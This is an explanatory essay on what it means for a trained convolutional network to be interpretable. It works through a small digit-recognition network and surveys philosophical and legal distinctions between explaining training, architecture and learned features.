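# What it means for a trained convolutional network to be interpretable

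## What a convolutional network consists of and how it is trained

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in a grid of numbers, usually an image, and returns an answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. It computes the answer through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights on thousands or millions of examples until the answers are mostly right. LeNet, one of the first such networks, dates from 1989 and was used in cash machines to read the digits on cheques. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) traces the development from LeNet to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and on to uses in medical imaging and self-driving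 cars.

These networks work well, but it is hard to say why they give the answers they do, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from merely watching a model's outputs, because it aims to establish what the model has learned and what drives its behaviour. But people often mean different things when they say that a network is or isn't interpretable. Some are talking about whether they know how its layers connect, others about whether they know how it learned, and others about whether they can read its weights or name what it has learned to detect. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of the network's parts.

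### From pixels to ten scores

The parts of a convolutional network are easiest to see in a small one, such as a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its only input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each pixel is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1.

The first layer holds 8 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that slides across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products, and adds a number called the bias. If every row of a filter is −1, 0, 1 and its bias is 0, the result is 0 for a patch of uniform brightness, 3 for a patch whose right-hand column is 1 and whose other pixels are 0, and −3 for the mirror image of that patch. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right.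 It is an invented example; in a real network, training sets the weights, and they may not form such a simple pattern.

The general rule for a convolutional layer, in a simplified form of the equation that Sze and colleagues give, is

O[u, x, y] = b[u] + Σₖ Σᵢ Σⱼ W[u, k, i, j] · I[k, x+i, y+j]

Here O is the output of filter u at position (x, y), b is the filter's bias, W its weights and I the input. The sums over i and j run over the filter's rows and columns, and the sum over k runs over the input's channels. A channel is one grid of values. A grey image has one channel, a colour image has three (red, green and blue), and a convolutional layer outputs one for each of its filters. If the filter may not extend past the image border ("no padding"), a 3 × 3 filter fits into the digit image at 26 × 26 positions, so the first layer's eight filters output eight channels of 26 × 26 values.

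The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the −3 above becomes 0. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Each resulting value is called an activation. A neuron is one position in one channel, and "unit" can mean either a neuron or a whole channel. Pooling then shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. This reduces a 26 by 26 channel to 13 by 13 and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

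The second stage does the same with 16 filters, except that their weights multiply the first stage's activations instead of pixels. This difference matters for anyone trying to interpret the weights later. Each filter spans all eight channels from the first stage, so it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights. The result is 16 channels of 11 by 11. Pooling reduces each channel to 5 by 5, dropping the eleventh row and column because they do not fit into blocks of two. That leaves 400 numbers. The final layer is fully connected. Each of its ten outputs has a separate weight for each of the 400 numbers, plus a bias. The outputs are scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the network predicts the digit with the highest score.

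| Stage | Values put out | Weights, with biases | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 filters of 3×3, ReLU | 26 × 26 × 8 | 8 × (9 + 1) = 80 | 48,672 |
| 2×2 pooling | 13 × 13 × 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 filters of 3×3, ReLU | 11 × 11 × 16 | 16 × (72 + 1) = 1,168 | 139,392 |
| 2×2 pooling | 5 × 5 × 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Final layer | 10 | 10 × (400 + 1) = 4,010 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 5,258 | 192,064 |

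A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 53 hours to work through one image. The final layer has about three quarters of the weights but does 2% of the multiplications, because it uses each weight once, while a filter reuses its few weights at every position.

AlexNet works in the same way at a different scale. It passes a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, then assigns it to one of 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3, so by the counting rule in the table it has 96 × (363 + 1) = 34,944 weights. Sze and colleagues count 61 million weights in the whole network and 724 million multiplications per image. These are again split unevenly between the two types of layer. According to *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), the convolutional layers hold 2.3 million of the weights and do 666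 million of the multiplications, while the fully connected layers account for 58.6 million of each.

Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Neural Network Interpretation*, concludes from numbers of this size that there is "no chance that we humans can follow the exact mapping" from input to prediction. That is plainly right for AlexNet but not quite right for the digit network, whose mapping a patient person could follow in 53 hours, or seven working days. Size is only part of the difficulty, though, because that person would know exactly how the ten scores came about and probably still couldn't say what about the image made it a 7.

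### Training

So far the digit network is only a layout. Its 5,258 weights start out mostly as small random numbers, and its answers are no better than guesses. To improve them one needs images with known answers, or labels, and a measure of how wrong the network is on them, the loss function. For digits the usual choice first turns the ten scores s into probabilities,

p(c) = e^s(c) / Σₖ e^s(k)

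and then takes as the loss −ln p of the correct digit. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.1, which is blind guessing, has a loss of 2.30 on that image. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at certainty it is 0.

The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the weights so as to bring the loss down, and nearly always it is some form of gradient descent. For every weight w the computer works out a slope, ∂L/∂w, which tells how fast the loss L would rise if that one weight grew slightly and all the others stayed put. It then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

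w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

The factor α is the learning rate. A procedure called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The computer applies the update rule many times, and no term in that rule stands for an edge, a loop or a digit.

Fidle's *Simple classification with CNN*, a teaching notebook hosted by the French research organisation CNRS, shows a complete run from March 2024. Its network has the same two convolutional stages as the small network, but an extra layer of 100 units before the output brings the total to 42,358 weights. During training it also uses dropout, which turns off units at random and adds no weights. The notebook trains the network on 60,000 labelled digits from MNIST, a standard collection. It updates the weights after each batch of 512 images and goes through the whole set 16 times, making 1,888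 updates in about three minutes. The average loss on the training images fell from 1.10 in the first pass to 0.11 in the last.

The notebook then tests the network on 10,000 images that were not used in training. The network got 98.74% of them right and misread 126. Training data and test data have to be separate because a network could do well on the training images by memorising them. A good test score shows that the network has learned something that carries over to new digits of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the network recognises them.

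The batch size, the number of passes and the learning rate are hyperparameters, settings that people choose and that the weight updates don't change. They can have large effects. For example, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes that a learning rate of 0.3 adjusts the weights three times as strongly as one of 0.1. The number of filters is also a hyperparameter, although it is part of the architecture, the layout of layers and connections. CoCalc's *mnist convnet*, a copy of a standard example for the programming library Keras, has the same layout as the small digit network but uses 32 and 64 filters instead of 8 and 16. Those two changes alone increase the number of weights from 5,258 to 34,826.

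Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and usually the order of the training images are random. The computer sets both using a random number generator, and a single number, called the seed, determines the generator's output. Running the same program on the same images with a different seed produces different weights.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The most confusing term is "feature", which has two meanings. Google's glossary defines it as "an input variable to a machine learning model". In that sense the digit network has 784 features, one per pixel, even before training. Interpretability researchers mostly mean something the network has learned to detect, such as a curve, a fur texture or a dog's snout. Molnar's chapter *Learned Features* uses both meanings in describing a network that predicts whether borrowers will default. The network's inputs are "features", such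 as the number of earlier loans, and a neuron's "learned feature" is some combination of those inputs.

Even within interpretability, the word "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the network and sometimes to a property of the input, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They recommend using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the thing in the system that carries the information) and its content (what the information is about). Researchers also disagree about which vehicles to call features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds: single neurons, directions in the space of activations, the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns in order to rewrite the activations, and the nodes of circuits (groups of units that compute something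 together). The paper attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, which seems fair.

The ambiguity of "feature" causes problems when someone counts features. The second stage of the small network has 16 channels regardless of training, so "it has 16 features" is true if "feature" means a channel, but this describes only the layout. We have to examine the trained network to find out how many properties of a handwritten digit those channels detect. There might be fewer than 16 if several channels respond to the same property, or more if one channel responds to several. Using "unit" for the component and "feature" for the property it responds to avoids most of this confusion.

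### Before, outside and after training

Everything about a trained network falls into one of three groups, according to where it comes from. The first group is the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, loss function, learning algorithm and hyperparameters that people choose before training starts. The recipe is short, and anyone who can read the code can know all of it. In the CoCalc example, the list of layers takes about a dozen lines of code, and a few more lines set the batch size, the number of passes over the data, the loss and the learning algorithm.

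The data and the random seed come from outside the training recipe. People select the data, but no one designed the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST's training set. The seed is more arbitrary still, because whoever chooses it can't predict what difference it will make.

The weights start as random numbers with no bearing on digits. Training determines their final values, and with them the features the network responds to and its behaviour on new images. Someone who has the recipe, the data and the seed can repeat the training and get the same weights, if the software does its arithmetic in the same order each time. They would still have to find out what those weights do.

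The line between before and after training is less clear in practice than in theory, because people look at the results and then change the recipe. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) reports that Alex Krizhevsky, for whom AlexNet is named, refined and retrained the network over a year until it beat its competitors. A recipe can therefore reflect the results of earlier networks that did worse, so "before training" has to mean before the run that produced the network in question.

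AlexNet also shows that people can inspect every number in a network and still be unable to say from those numbers how it tells a cat from a dog. The Computer History Museum and Google released its original source code on 20 March 2025, and a trained copy had already been available for years. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives a download address for the copy and reports that it contains 60,965,224 numbers, about 244 megabytes. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the number of neurons as 650,000, and anyone with a computer can work out the activation of each one for any picture. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wrote that although one can point to the weights and the arithmetic of networks like this, "we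 cannot say how it classifies an image" as one of a cat or of a dog. Barez and colleagues still start from this premise in November 2026, writing that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

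## Choosing what has to be explained, and to whom

To judge a claim that a network is interpretable, a reader first has to know what the claim is about. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and asked whether it applied to "features, parameters, models, or training algorithms". Parameters are the weights, and by features Lipton mostly means the inputs.

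He also separates transparency, which means showing how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about an output without showing how the model reached it. A program that points to similar past cases gives a post-hoc explanation. Transparency comes in three kinds, and the digit network does differently on each.

### Three kinds of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the weights and do the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human thought allow only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement. By that standard the digit network is borderline, at 53 hours an image, and AlexNet is not simulatable, since one image would take about 23 years without sleep. Lipton adds that a large model may need little computation for each prediction, as with a decision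 tree that has a great many branches but follows only one of them each time. Convolutional networks need a lot of computation for their size, because they reuse their filters. The digit network's weights would fit on about ten printed pages, but one image takes about 37 multiplications for every weight.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that working through one input does not make a whole model transparent. If it did, a program would count as transparent even if the only path anyone could trace ended immediately in an error message. The objection holds for the digit network. Someone who has worked through one image of a 7 can't say what the network will do with the next image. No one can work through all the images either, because 784 pixels with 256 possible values each allow more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ of them. Creel concludes that transparency requires knowing how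 the parts of the system work together, which would also cover inputs that nobody has traced.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The digit network's inputs meet this standard, since a pixel's value is a brightness. A first-stage filter may meet it too, if training happens to give it a pattern like the edge detector's. But a second-stage weight multiplies the activation of a first-stage channel, so explaining the weight requires first explaining that channel. The 4,000 weights of the final layer depend in the same way on the stage before them.

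Lipton warns against relying on this kind of transparency even in a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or poor immunity. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* describes a similar case, in which a model predicts house prices from size and number of rooms. The model may give the number of rooms a negative weight, because at a given size buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms. So people can misread a weight in isolation even when a model has only two familiar inputs.

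*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can describe the shape of the error surface and prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked such guarantees. If someone proved one for the digit network, a bank that used the network to read cheques would know that training would succeed again on next year's cheques. The proof would not help the bank understand why the network read a particular scrawl as a 7.

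### The learning algorithm and the learned model

Lipton had already made this distinction in a KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. He wrote that one can understand the algorithm that produced a model without knowing how the model works, and that people outside machine learning who ask for interpretability usually want to know about the model.

Molnar distinguishes understanding a learning algorithm from understanding a particular model or prediction, and uses convolutional networks as his example. He counts the explanation that these networks learn edge detectors in their lowest layers as understanding of the algorithm. But the update rule doesn't mention edges, and people know that first layers tend to detect them from looking inside many trained networks. The explanation is therefore a generalisation about learned models, and someone would still have to inspect the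 digit network to see whether its eight filters detect edges. Molnar also divides understanding of a model by scope: the whole model, one part of it, a single prediction or a group of predictions. He doubts that anyone can understand a whole model, even a linear one with five inputs.

Creel also distinguishes three kinds of transparency, but she divides the subject differently because she is considering all scientific software. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. She argues that one can have any of them without the others.

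The digit network can go wrong at each of these levels. The pooling step might drop the eleventh row and column or pad them with zeros. This is a structural matter, and a diagram of the layers might not show it. Suppose instead that someone trains the network on pixel values between 0 and 1 but later forgets to divide by 255 when using it. The algorithm and the code are both correct, and only examining the run will show why the answers are bad. Creel describes similar real cases. Cosmologists found coding errors by comparing two standard software packages that should have computed the same function, and cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes.

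Creel notes in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Functional transparency covers both, and she encourages others to subdivide it. Trained networks require this subdivision because, as she says, we may know how the learning algorithm works and still not know how the learned one arrives at a classification.

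The philosopher Florian Boge calls these two gaps *how-opacity* and *what-opacity*. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned (reported in Søgaard, 2024, *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*). Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity, so a full account of the training might not explain what the network has learned. He also thinks that only deep networks have what-opacity. Søgaard doubts that deep networks are special in this way, and his own definitions apply to any model that learns from data.

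### What makes a network opaque

Søgaard calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. He compares two reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer: a patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour, or the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. Training-opacity concerns how a particular set of images led to the network's weights, whereas Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns whether training will converge on any data.

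Søgaard then tries to find out which property of deep networks causes each kind of opacity. He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and considers whether the model has become opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network could miss a cause, because the network would stay opaque if there were others, just as a book on a hard topic stays hard to read when its long sentences are shortened. His starting points are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separately estimated probabilities. One of his trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and blue cylinders and red boxes in the other.

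| Property | Søgaard's case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large size | A tree with millions of nested conditions, or a Naive Bayes classifier with millions of weights | Yes | No, since each weight is still easy to compute from the data |
| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes classifier, which already works with probabilities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The tree for cylinders and boxes, which is already nonlinear | No | No |
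| Weights without a defined meaning | A small tree that uses a compound variable, such as mass computed from volume and density | No | No |
| Training in small batches whose order matters | A network with only two weights | No | Yes, unless every order leads to the same model |

The result for training is convincing. The Fidle notebook's run made 1,888 updates to 42,358 weights, or about 80 million small changes, and each depended on the state left by earlier ones. Søgaard compares explaining how a network got its weights to explaining how someone became who they are, which would take a complete record of their past.

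His result for size is easier to dispute because it depends on readers agreeing that a huge Naive Bayes classifier is opaque. Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to say at first that it isn't, since one can go through its weights one by one. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) take the same view in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. By their definition, a linear model with very many inputs is interpretable, and so is the source code of the Linux operating system, even though a developer may find it overwhelming.

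Another critic might say that the properties cause opacity in combination. Søgaard replies that online random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, share the size, the undefined weights and the batch training of deep networks, yet some people still consider them transparent. This reply is hard to reconcile with his own claim that size is enough to make a model opaque. He has found no small inference-opaque models in the literature and proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that none exist, though he admits that he can't prove size is the only cause.

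Søgaard also tends to count objections as support. If someone says that one ReLU is easy to follow and a long chain of them is not, he answers that the chain's length is a matter of size too. He gives the same answer about variables that combine hundreds of others. That may be right, but "size" then means how many things interact, not just how many weights there are. The digit network is small by current standards, and it is hard to follow mostly because the second-stage channels have no names. If someone could correctly say what each of the 16 detects, the same 5,258 weights would be much easier to follow. Søgaard could reply that names are a kind of summary, and that people cope with size by summarising. He does describe the remedy as summarising. An explanation shorter than the network has to leave things out, as a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* does, and the shorter it gets,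 the less faithful it is likely to be.

### Where researchers draw the boundary

Despite these distinctions, researchers do not agree on how to use the word "interpretability". *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) follows Lipton in counting an understanding of "the training process and dynamics" as one meaning of the word. Its classification of interpretation methods includes a class for mathematical work on optimisation and on why networks generalise. In a survey from the same year, Zhang and colleagues apply the word only to the trained network and leave out the loss surface and generalisation, which they assign to "a much broader field".

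So a new theorem about the loss surface of convolutional networks would count as progress in interpretability according to one survey but not the other. The label matters mainly because readers may assume that a theorem classed as interpretability explains a network's answers. Zhang and colleagues' usage is safer for that reason.

The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the two terms in a third way. They hold that interpretability lies primarily in a model's form, not in the particular values of its parameters, and they use "explainability" for the further step of connecting the model to what scientists know about the subject. For example, they consider Newton's law of gravity equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is 1.0.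 The formula alone shows that the force is proportional to the constant and that closed orbits are possible. They allow for exceptions, such as a parameter that simplifies the model because it is zero.

Taken strictly, this view would make the digit network about as interpretable before training as after it, because training changes only the numbers. The view suits Newton's law better than a filter, because the formula determines what the gravitational constant does whatever its value, while a filter's values determine what it detects. Rotating a 3 by 3 grid of −1, 0 and 1 by 90 degrees, for example, turns a detector of vertical edges into a detector of horizontal ones. Gambhir and colleagues don't keep to the strict reading, since they count inspecting a convolutional layer's learned filters as a way of interpreting it.

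### Asking about the purpose instead

The word "interpretability" has so many meanings that one might give it up, and Krishnan (2020) comes close to recommending this in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they overlook other ways to achieve those ends. For example, a bank that worries whether its cheque reader makes more mistakes with older customers' handwriting can count the mistakes by age, without examining the network's weights.

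Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think this conclusion "too quick". They reply that interpretability may have value in itself, and that it may be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. The first reply is weak by their own account, because they concede that people seek to understand only phenomena they find worth studying. The comparison with money is better, but it works only if one kind of understanding can serve every purpose. That seems unlikely given the distinctions above, since knowing how training converges, for example, won't help anyone explain a refused loan.

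Lipton describes a case that is a stronger answer to Krishnan. Researchers had trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients lower priority. Counting errors would not have revealed the danger, since the prediction was correct for the patients in the data. Someone had to find out what the model had learned about asthma. Krishnan could still say that the purpose was safety and that a careful study of how the hospitals had treated their patients might have served it too, but someone would have had to suspect asthma before doing that study. Her advice to state the purpose first is sound, and in some cases that purpose will require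 looking inside the model.

### Who is asking

Beisbart and Räz report that the philosopher Carlos Zednik proposes sorting questions by who asks them. The people who build a model typically ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while a person affected by one of its decisions is more likely to ask why the model made it. A developer whose digit network misreads some test images may need all of Creel's kinds of knowledge, because the fault could lie in the code, the data or what the network has learned.

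Scientists tend to ask what a network has found. At the Large Hadron Collider, software discards all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Creel reports that physicists considered using deep learning for this, and that some called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check what the software threw away. Their question is which features the network responds to. But a scientist's difficulty can also lie outside the network. Beisbart and Räz describe Emily Sullivan's argument about a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. She argues that uncertainty about how the model relates to the disease limits scientists' understanding of it more than ignorance of the model's inner workings does.

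A doctor considering one patient needs to know, in medical terms, what in the scan led to the network's answer, and a general description of the network can't replace that. But the pneumonia case shows that a doctor also has reason to ask which relationships the model relies on across patients, since the same relationship may be harmless in a forecast but dangerous in a treatment decision.

European law now partly answers what has to be explained to people affected by a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what that requires. The Court ruled on 27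 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court also found that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

The Court also ruled out a detailed description of every step. If the digit network had made the decision, a list of all its multiplications would therefore not have been enough, although Lipton's simulatability calls for just such a list. The Court suggested telling the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can establish this from the trained model's behaviour, without identifying any feature inside it. But the explanation must be true of the model in use. The Austrian court had noted that the information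 the customer received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the refusal.

Regulators want a different kind of information. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation from providers of high-risk systems, including the system's general logic, main design choices, architecture, training data and test results. Most of this concerns the training recipe, the data and the outward behaviour, which a provider could describe without knowing what any unit detects. The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

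In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration took a similar approach in its draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, which recommended that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, outputs, architecture, development, data and evidence of performance. Zhang and colleagues had written that regulators usually want to know the biological mechanism behind a new drug as well as the trial results, and that "the same goes for medical devices". A manufacturer could follow most of the draft's recommendations on describing a model and still be unable to explain how the trained network distinguishes a tumour from a shadow.

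| Question | Who is likely to ask it | What has to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program do what its designers intended, on the data it really receives? | Developer | The code and the particular run |
| Will training work again on new data? | Developer | The learning algorithm and the loss landscape |
| Would other settings, another seed or other data have produced a different network? | Developer, scientist | The hyperparameters, the seed and the data |
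| What did the provider build, from what data, and how well does it perform? | Regulator | The training recipe, the data and the test results |
| What has the network found in the data? | Scientist | The learned features |
| What in this scan led to this answer? | Doctor | The features active on this input and the weights that combine them |
| Which of my data counted, and what change would have altered the result? | Person affected by a decision | The trained model's behaviour on that person's data and on altered versions of it |

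## What the architecture explains

An investigator can examine the architecture first and draw some conclusions from it whatever the weights are. For the digit network, these conclusions concern which pixels can affect which units, which calculations share weights, and what happens when the digit moves.

### What follows from the layout

A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. In the digit network, a first-stage neuron depends on 3 by 3 pixels, the size of its filter. Each pooled value is computed from a 2 by 2 block of these neurons, so it depends on 4 by 4 pixels, and neighbouring pooled values lie two pixels apart. A second-stage filter spans three pooled values in each direction, so its neurons have receptive fields 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 pixels on each side. The second pooling step widens this to 10 by 10.

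No unit before the final layer receives input from more than a 10 by 10 pixel patch of the image. MNIST digits are about 20 pixels tall, so none of these units can respond to a whole digit. The final layer only adds, so each score is a bias plus 25 contributions, one for each patch, and anyone who has the trained weights can compute each contribution exactly.

The last two rows and last two columns of the image, 108 pixels in all, cannot affect the scores, whatever weights training produces. The patches start four pixels apart, so the last of the five in each row ends at pixel 4 × 4 + 10 = 26, but the image is 28 pixels wide. The pixels beyond that are lost because the second pooling step drops the eleventh row and column of its input. The layout alone therefore fully explains why the network ignores these pixels. Deep networks rarely allow such conclusions, because their later units usually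 have receptive fields that cover the whole image.

If the filters didn't share their weights across positions, each of the first stage's 5,408 neurons would have its own nine weights and bias, and the stage would need 54,080 parameters instead of 80. The second stage would need 141,328 instead of 1,168. Sharing also means that someone who finds out what a channel detects in one corner of the image knows what it detects everywhere.

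Because of weight sharing, moving the image by one pixel moves the first stage's activations by one position, except at the border. Pooling absorbs some shifts completely but not others, so the architecture doesn't make the network's output independent of an object's position, though people sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0. Max pooling in pairs gives 0, 5, 0. If the row moves one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, and pooling gives 0, 5, 5, as if the pattern had doubled in width. But a single 5 gives 0, 5, 0 whether it is in third or fourth place.

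The final layer causes a larger problem. After a shift of four pixels, the 5 by 5 grids that enter it move by exactly one cell, so every activation is multiplied by a different weight. The architecture doesn't force those weights to be similar, and training on centred digits does little to make them similar. If a digit moves far enough to the right, its edge also falls in the two columns that don't affect the output. Some networks avoid the final layer's problem by first averaging each channel over all positions, but the pooling problem remains. A test on shifted digits can show how well a particular network handles them.

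### The same layout with other weights

All of this holds for any setting of the 5,258 weights, including useless ones. With every weight at 0, the digit network gives each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image. Swapping the 401 numbers behind the score for 3 with the 401 behind the score for 8 makes a good network label 3s as 8s and 8s as 3s. A network with the same layout could also have memorised random labels for a small set of images and learned nothing useful. All three networks have the same receptive fields and the same 108 dead pixels.

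The architecture makes some calculations easier for a network to reach than others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which networks with random weights already produced useful representations of images, and in which a network that started with random weights and was trained on a single image could remove noise from it. But we can't tell from the architecture which of these calculations a trained network performs.

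*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) names this difference. (This Zhang is not the author of the 2020 survey.) An interpretation is *generic* if it applies to every setting of the weights. For example, some researchers describe convolutional networks as an algorithm for sparse coding, which rewrites an image as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. This description gives each layer a role but doesn't identify the patterns in the dictionary. A *specific* interpretation depends on the values of the weights, so different weights correspond to different algorithms. The physicists who place interpretability mainly in a model's form want something close to a generic interpretation.

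Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing an architecture that mirrors a known algorithm may not give the trained network a specific interpretation, because ordinary training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. They call the result the algorithmic alignment gap.

### Starting from a known algorithm

Their remedy assumes that a texture such as gravel looks statistically alike all over, so averages across one picture of gravel should come close to the averages for gravel of that kind. If different textures have different averages, a program can tell them apart by computing the right averages.

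To compute them, Zhang and colleagues use the scattering transform, an algorithm that involves no learning. It slides wavelets across the image, which are small patterns of ripples with a fixed scale and direction. It keeps the strength of each response and discards the exact position of the ripples. Then it applies wavelets to the result, takes the strength again, and averages over space. For two rounds,

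S = | | x ⋆ ψ₁ | ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

where x is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ does the averaging and ⋆ means sliding one pattern across another. Since these are convolutions followed by a simple nonlinear step, one can write the transform as a convolutional network whose weights, Θ₀, are known in advance. Before training, every filter in that network has a stated purpose.

Real photographs don't fit the assumption exactly, so the weights have to adapt. The training loss includes an extra term, λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖², which grows with the distance between the current weights Θ and the original weights Θ₀. A larger λ keeps the network closer to the algorithm. The paper also proves, under a condition on the network's stability, a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound grows with the distance the weights are allowed to move and shrinks with the square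 root of the number of training images. The paper uses the bound to motivate the method and doesn't compute its value for the trained networks.

The experiments used four image collections: DTD and SuroTex (textures), EuroSAT (satellite images) and MINC-2500 (materials in everyday photographs). The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over repeated runs. The last column gives results for an older design that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns other layers between them.

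| Collection and share of training data | Same layout, random start | Scattering, filters fixed | Scattering start, λ = 0 | Scattering start, λ = 1 | Fixed wavelets with learned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 11.1 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 34.1 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 45.4 | 27.8 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 92.0 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
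| MINC-2500, 0.2% | 11.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| MINC-2500, all | 55.4 | 40.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 49.0 | 34.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

Starting from the known algorithm clearly helps when images are scarce. With all the data, however, the penalty for moving away from it lowered accuracy on all four collections. On MINC-2500, the least texture-like, accuracy fell by seven points, to below that of a network that started from random weights.

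The penalty kept the filters readable. Zhang and colleagues matched each trained filter to the most similar wavelet and compared its direction, frequency and width with those of the original. At λ = 1 these had hardly changed, but at λ = 0 they had changed substantially on every collection except EuroSAT. The networks with the clearest interpretation were usually not the most accurate. Training also sets the weights of the final classifier, so knowing that every filter is a wavelet doesn't show which of the many averages led to the classification "woven".

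The method also needs a suitable algorithm to start from. The scattering transform would be a poor choice for digits, because the usual wavelets respond equally strongly to a pattern and to the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees. Averaging the responses over the whole image therefore gives identical results for a 6 and the 9 made by rotating it.

### Architectures designed to be readable

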